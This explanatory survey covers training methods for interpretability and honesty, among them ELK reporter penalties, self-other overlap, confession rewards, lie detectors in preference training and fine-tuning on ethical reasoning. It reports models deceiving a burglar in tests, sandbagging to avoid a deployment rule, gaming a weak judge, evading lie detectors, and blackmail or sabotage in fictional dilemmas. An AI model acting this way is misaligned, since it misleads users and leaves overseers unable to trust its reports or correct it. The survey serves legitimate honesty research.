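Suppose the task is to add three numbers, and the causal model first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The developer chooses a group of neurons that should represent S. The program runs the network on a source input, 4 + 5 + 6, and records those neurons' activations. It then runs the network on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, and overwrites the same neurons with the recorded values. In the causal model, the same swap replaces S = 3 with S = 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The network's target is therefore 12, which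 is the right answer to neither input. The loss is

L = Σ over pairs (b, s) of CE( causal model's output after the swap, network's output after the swap )

where b is the base input, s is the source input and CE is the cross-entropy.

Gradients pass through the swap because, unlike sampling a token, it involves no discrete choice. Activations are continuous numbers, and copying a number has a derivative of 1. Backpropagation continues into the source run through the copied neurons and into the base run through the neurons that kept their own values, so the weights below the swap receive updates from both runs. The causal model only supplies a constant target, so it doesn't need a gradient and can be an ordinary program. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for such interventions, includes an example of this training with GPT-2.

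If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model correctly describes how the network computes, at the chosen level of detail. A network can give the right answer for every input without meeting this condition. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that computes "A and B" correctly for all four inputs. One neuron should represent A and the other B, but each also responds slightly to the other input. The first neuron's value is 0.50 when both inputs are true and 0.45 when only A is. Copying the 0.45 into a run where both are true lowers the total enough to turn the output from true to false, although A is true in both runs. The network matched the causal model in 26 of 32 swaps, and a single training update raised this to all 32.

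A larger experiment used grids of four handwritten digits, where the top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training data left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test consisted of those combinations.

| Training | Accuracy on new combinations | Matches with the causal model after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Extra training inputs made by swapping image quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |
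| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, with swaps only within one position | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row shows where the improvement came from. The successful version could copy the internal state for one position into another, which assumes that the network should represent a digit the same way wherever it appears. These swaps also put digits in positions where ordinary training didn't show them, giving the network that missing information. Swapping parts of the images supplied nearly as much of it.

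Experiments with the language model BERT show more clearly that a model can answer correctly without having the intended internal structure. The task was to judge whether one artificial sentence follows from another. Training on extra sentences gave near-perfect accuracy, but BERT still matched the causal model poorly after swaps. Interchange intervention training reached nearly 100% on both measures when the researchers placed the causal variable in the sixth layer or later.

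The method requires a correct causal model and a suitable place in the network for each of its variables. On the digit task, placing the variables close to the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to forecast blood sugar in diabetes, notes that different placements can give different results. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) applies it to spelling tasks such as reversing a word, where the rules are fully known. Nobody has a correct causal model for most of what people ask a chatbot. If a developer supplied an incorrect one, such as a model in which barometers cause storms, the loss could still reach zero, and the network would have learned the incorrect model.

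### Features without effects

Probes and similar tools may find information in a network that the network does not use. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, tested this with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal state as a set of features, with only a few active at once. In a small model trained on artificial English, they found a feature active only on adjectives. Setting it to high or low values had essentially no visible effect on the model's output.

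They then added a causal term to the autoencoder's training. The program blends the features of two similar tokens and penalizes the difference between the resulting output and the same blend of the two separate outputs:

L_causal = ‖ g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) − [λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)] ‖²

Here l₁ and l₂ are the features of the two tokens, g computes the output from them, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend. With this term, changing the adjective feature altered the mix of words in the predicted way, though large changes also made the sentences ungrammatical.

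The formula favors features that have a linear relationship to the output, a bias that Menon and colleagues point out. The method found features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, which in this language determine the next word by themselves. It found none for nouns, where the next word depends on the noun's role in the sentence, and none in two other artificial languages that require counting. The formula also gives zero if the features have no effect, because a constant output is the same before and after blending. Only the separate requirement that the autoencoder reproduce the network's internal state rules that out.

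## Losses and rewards meant to make a model honest

A model can have low penalties on confidence, contradictions and causes while giving answers that differ from what it represents as true. Honesty in the sense used by Ren and colleagues depends on the model's belief, so a developer who wants to penalize dishonesty has to know what the model believes. An answer key isn't enough to determine this, because a wrong answer could be an honest mistake or a lie. A correct answer can also be dishonest. Suppose a model represents a bridge as open but answers "closed" because graders usually reward that answer. If "closed" is also the answer in the key, training on the key would reinforce giving the answer graders reward instead of the one the model represents as true.

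Some researchers try to create the missing label by training a model to lie about something it has already learned. *Did you lie?* notes that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead have changed its belief or be producing the sentence as a reflex. The post examines seven families of such models and finds only limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss similar problems for detectors that read a model's internal state, and add that many would also affect simpler methods, such as asking the model whether it just lied.

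### Penalties on a reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it represents when people cannot check the answer. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera feed and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. If a robber tampers with the camera, the predicted video may look normal, although the predictor had to represent the tampering somewhere to predict the video correctly. The developer therefore adds a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

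People can only label the cases they understand, and two different reporters give the same answers on those cases. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's variables into human concepts and reports them. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Both have the same training loss, so the loss does not favour the direct translator, which is the honest one. If the labellers make any mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

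Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a penalty:

L = L_answers + λ · penalty(reporter)

The first term is equal for both reporters, so the penalty decides between them. They examine five penalties and find a counterexample to each.

Penalizing complexity, for instance with weight decay, might favor the honest translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people interpret the world, while the translator only needs definitions of the concepts in the question. But the translator, unlike the simulator, grows with the predictor. Suppose simulating a person takes a million parameters. If translation takes 100,000 parameters for a small predictor and ten million for a large one, the penalty selects the honest translator for the small predictor and the dishonest simulator for the large one.

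A penalty on computation time relies on a similar difference. The simulator has to reason through the human's view of the scene for every question, while the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. The penalty fails if the training questions need little reasoning, because the simulator then needs only a small, fixed amount of computation, while the translator still needs more as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as weaker than the one to the complexity penalty, since a developer might find training questions hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

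The third penalty discourages reliance on "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late. The simulator needs the finished video, while the translator can read off the diamond's location earlier. A developer could attach a reporter at every layer of the network and favour those that branch off early, while also limiting the reporter's own computation. In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera shows a false image, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter can therefore finish sooner than an honest one by answering "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is settled.

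The translator also depends on the details of one predictor, whereas the simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video. This suggests penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. A dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and answering nonsense whenever it is attached to a different one. That takes few parameters if the predictor follows simple rules, even if it has an enormous number of variables, as a low-level simulation of physics would.

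The last penalty is for inconsistency across inputs. If two situations are nearly identical but tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator will report tampering only in that one, and a person comparing the answers might notice the inconsistency. But a reporter can learn to give answers that pass whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists and may take little computation, though they call this argument "very far from watertight". The negation-consistency probe has a related weakness, because it can achieve a low loss while tracking something other than truth.

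These failures are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues reject a method after a single plausible counterexample because they want one that works whatever form the predictor takes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* applies the same standard to later proposals. Its counterexample to one group of proposals is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the worlds compatible with what people can see. The reporter's answers depend closely on the internal state but do not report what that state represents.

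### Overlap between self and other

The penalties above need a separate reporter. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, instead change how the model itself processes a situation. They start from findings in neuroscience that unusually altruistic people show more overlap between the brain's responses to their own experiences and to other people's. Their loss makes a language model's activations more alike for prompts about itself and prompts about someone else:

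L_SOO = mean squared difference between A_self and A_other

In a typical prompt for A_self, the model intends to steal a vase and has to recommend a room to itself. In the matching prompt for A_other, Bob intends to steal the vase and the model has to recommend a room to him. The program compares the attention component's output in one chosen layer on the two prompts. Everything in the loss is continuous, so ordinary backpropagation works, and nobody has to label any statement as honest.

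In the test, the model shares a house with a burglar called Bob. Both want to steal the more expensive of two objects, and Bob asks which room it is in. Naming the other room counts as deception. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers. In the last two scenarios, which the training prompts did not cover, all three models deceived Bob at least 98% of the time before training.

| Model | Before | Told to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
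|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

The effect carried over well in the two larger models, but the smallest showed almost none of it in the treasure hunt. The larger models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, also fell by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, from 8.8 and 9.0.

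What the models learned is less clear. A model that named the room with the more valuable object whatever Bob asked would get a perfect score. To rule this out, the test would need cases in which the honest answer is the room with the cheaper object. Carauleanu and colleagues checked that the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, the two smaller models always said correctly where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95% of the time.

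The link between overlap and honesty is also uncertain. Gemma's deception fell by 91 points, but the difference between its "self" and "other" activations, averaged over one type of layer, stayed at 0.527. The researchers then looked at the attention layers, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.7. Some reduction there is unsurprising, since the loss acts on an attention output.

### Rewards for abstaining

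Reinforcement learning can reward a model for declining to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and trains with GRPO. A guess with a chance p of being right earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, so abstaining is better whenever p is below 50%. A developer can move this threshold. If a wrong answer costs c, the model should answer only if p is above c/(1 + c), which is 75% for a cost of 3.

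GRPO compares an abstention's reward with the average for its group of responses. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If a group of eight contains one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.5, so training makes abstention more likely. With four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is 0.25, and training makes abstention less likely.

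In *TruthRL*'s experiments, a two-valued reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-valued reward kept it at a meaningful level. The paper also reports that abstention declined over training in groups that contained at least one right answer. But abstention scores below the group average only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, so one right answer may not be enough to discourage it.

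This reward discourages bluffing, but its label still comes from an answer key, so it penalizes an honest mistake as much as a lie. It also ignores how confident the model is in the answers it gives, so a model that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure give the same unqualified reply. RLCR preserves this difference by having the model state its confidence.

### A separate reward for confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for reporting honestly on its own answers. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking replies to a user, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The confession lists the instructions the reply should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession on completeness and accuracy. This score affects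 only the confession's reward, so admitting to a shortcut doesn't lower the reward for the original reply.

The judge needs no ground-truth label, which is useful because a developer who knew about a violation could penalize it directly. But without a label the judge can make mistakes, and a model might learn to deceive it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest solution passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes 50% of the time, so the task reward favours the trick. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can instead point to the trick it used. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more.

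OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write sentences with prescribed numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had twelve words. The judge's accuracy on the replies fell during training, but the confessions improved until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

OpenAI reports that, across several tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the probability of the model breaking an instruction and then not confessing was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all responses rather than of violations, so the proportion of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That proportion would be 22% if it broke them in 20% of responses, and about 7% if it did so in 60%.

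The follow-up by Barak and colleagues compares confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved badly, its confessions after training more often listed the behaviour as a failed objective and less often expressed uncertainty about whether anything had happened. On a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), confessions seemed to get worse. In most of these cases, the confession included the fact that the model had submitted wrong answers but omitted that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

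The confessions may have become more thorough rather than more honest. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions came from confusion, where the model hadn't noticed its mistake or the instructions were ambiguous. A model that reviews its work more carefully would improve on such cases even if it hadn't been lying before. A clearer test of honesty would use situations in which the model conceals what it did when it hasn't had this training.

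The argument for confessions also assumes that the judge can check them. One contributor to the forum discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepts that honesty is probably easier today but doubts that this will last. An admission comes with evidence, but if the model reports that nothing went wrong, checking the report is as hard as checking the original answer. The model could then do well by predicting what the judge will believe, much like the human simulator.

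Barak and colleagues see confessions as a complement to reading a model's written reasoning. On tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitoring model often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though the confession sometimes helped. The confession also has a fixed structure, so it may not reveal problems nobody thought to ask about.

### Lie detectors in preference training

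Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, use a lie detector to decide which responses need careful review. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one example, a company's records state that its app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks if anything unusual has happened, the truthful response describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A response counts as deceptive if it contradicts information earlier in the conversation, which gives a clear label only because the prompt contains the truth.

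The detector is a linear classifier that reads the model's activations in the middle layer at the end of a response. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. Responses that it flags go to an expensive reviewer who recognises lies, and the others go to a cheap one who tends to prefer them. In place of human reviewers, the experiment assigns a reward of 1 to a truthful response, −1 to a lie that the detector catches and 2 to a lie that it misses. The probability that the lie wins a comparison is

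exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

which is 73% for a missed lie. For a caught one the formula gives 12%, although the paper states about 5%. With a detector that catches 90% of lies, the formula implies that the lie wins 18% of all comparisons. The detector affects only these labels, so no gradient passes through it. The model then learns from the labels, either directly through DPO or through a reward model and GRPO.

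Detectors used this way share a risk with activation losses and confession judges. Researchers validate a measure of honesty on responses from before training, but training changes the responses, and the measure may no longer track honesty as it did. Cundy and Gleave found that, under some conditions, the trained models were still mostly deceptive but the detector rarely caught them.

Under other conditions, training did produce honest models. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data. They also found it safer to train on existing responses, as DPO does, than on responses the model generates during training. With realistic detectors, DPO kept deception below 25%. In one run with a detector that caught 82% of lies, 15% of responses were deceptive. In a GRPO run with a detector that caught 95% of lies, 8% were deceptive.

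A strong KL penalty also helped by keeping the model close to its starting point. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the penalty's weight increased. This works only if the starting model is honest. The Llama models had already been trained to be honest, and the same penalty would tend to preserve a dishonest model's habits. The last recommendation is to keep a separate monitor out of training and use it to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training.

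*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to models with up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, the share of responses that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still far more than the detector's 1% miss rate might suggest. The paper also found that once the detector was trained, rejecting every flagged response instead of using the expensive reviewer made almost no difference to the results.

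Both versions depend on the detector rarely flagging honest responses, and this held only when its training data resembled the data it was used on. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and up to 67% for Qwen. Each wrongly flagged response would be sent for unnecessary review. A detector trained on other models' text also did badly on a model's own responses.

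Hollinsworth and colleagues call the setting somewhat contrived, because a monitor that read the conversation could easily find every lie and would outperform one that reads activations. A more useful test would hide the relevant information from the monitor that reads the conversation. Even a perfect lie detector would not catch all dishonesty, because a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, as a 2026 study published by Anthropic notes.

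### Training on honest answers and on reasons

The simplest approach is to fine-tune the model on general examples of honesty, which needs no detector or special loss. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, compared this with other methods in five settings where models made statements they seemed to believe were false. Fine-tuning raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Asking the model separately whether a statement was a lie worked well for detecting lies, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. Even models trained to lie could often identify their lies this way.

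Honesty training should be compared with equivalent dishonest training, because a gain may come from something other than the honest content. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment that made this comparison. Some training examples ended with a final answer that matched the reasoning before it, such as that a text's author was probably a woman. Others ended with the opposite answer. The researchers then tested the models on unrelated tasks, including 90 questions on topics that the Chinese state censors. Training changed the models' behaviour in the same way whether the final answers had been true or false, so the effect must have come from something both sets of examples shared, such as their subject or format. This doesn't contradict the Anthropic result, which used different training data.

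The effect of training examples can depend heavily on what they contain besides the right behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this for misconduct more broadly. The researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of written responses, using ordinary supervised training with no added penalty.

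| Training data | Size in tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every training example showed the assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test, yet the rate fell by only seven points. For the next row, the researchers got better responses by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, then removed those instructions before training. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave. "Reasoning" here means the explanation a user would see, not a hidden chain of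 thought.

The advice data differed much more from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to advise. Yet training on it matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so the quality of the responses seems to have mattered more than the advice format.

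Documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. Training on a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not deal with blackmail or similar temptations. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The methods differed most in how well their effects extended beyond the training situations. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the measured rate of misconduct but did not improve the results of separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. Of the models compared on an older version of the audit, the one trained on advice had the best overall score. Similarly, of two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from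 that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training risky because it removes little of the misconduct but makes the test less able to reveal it.
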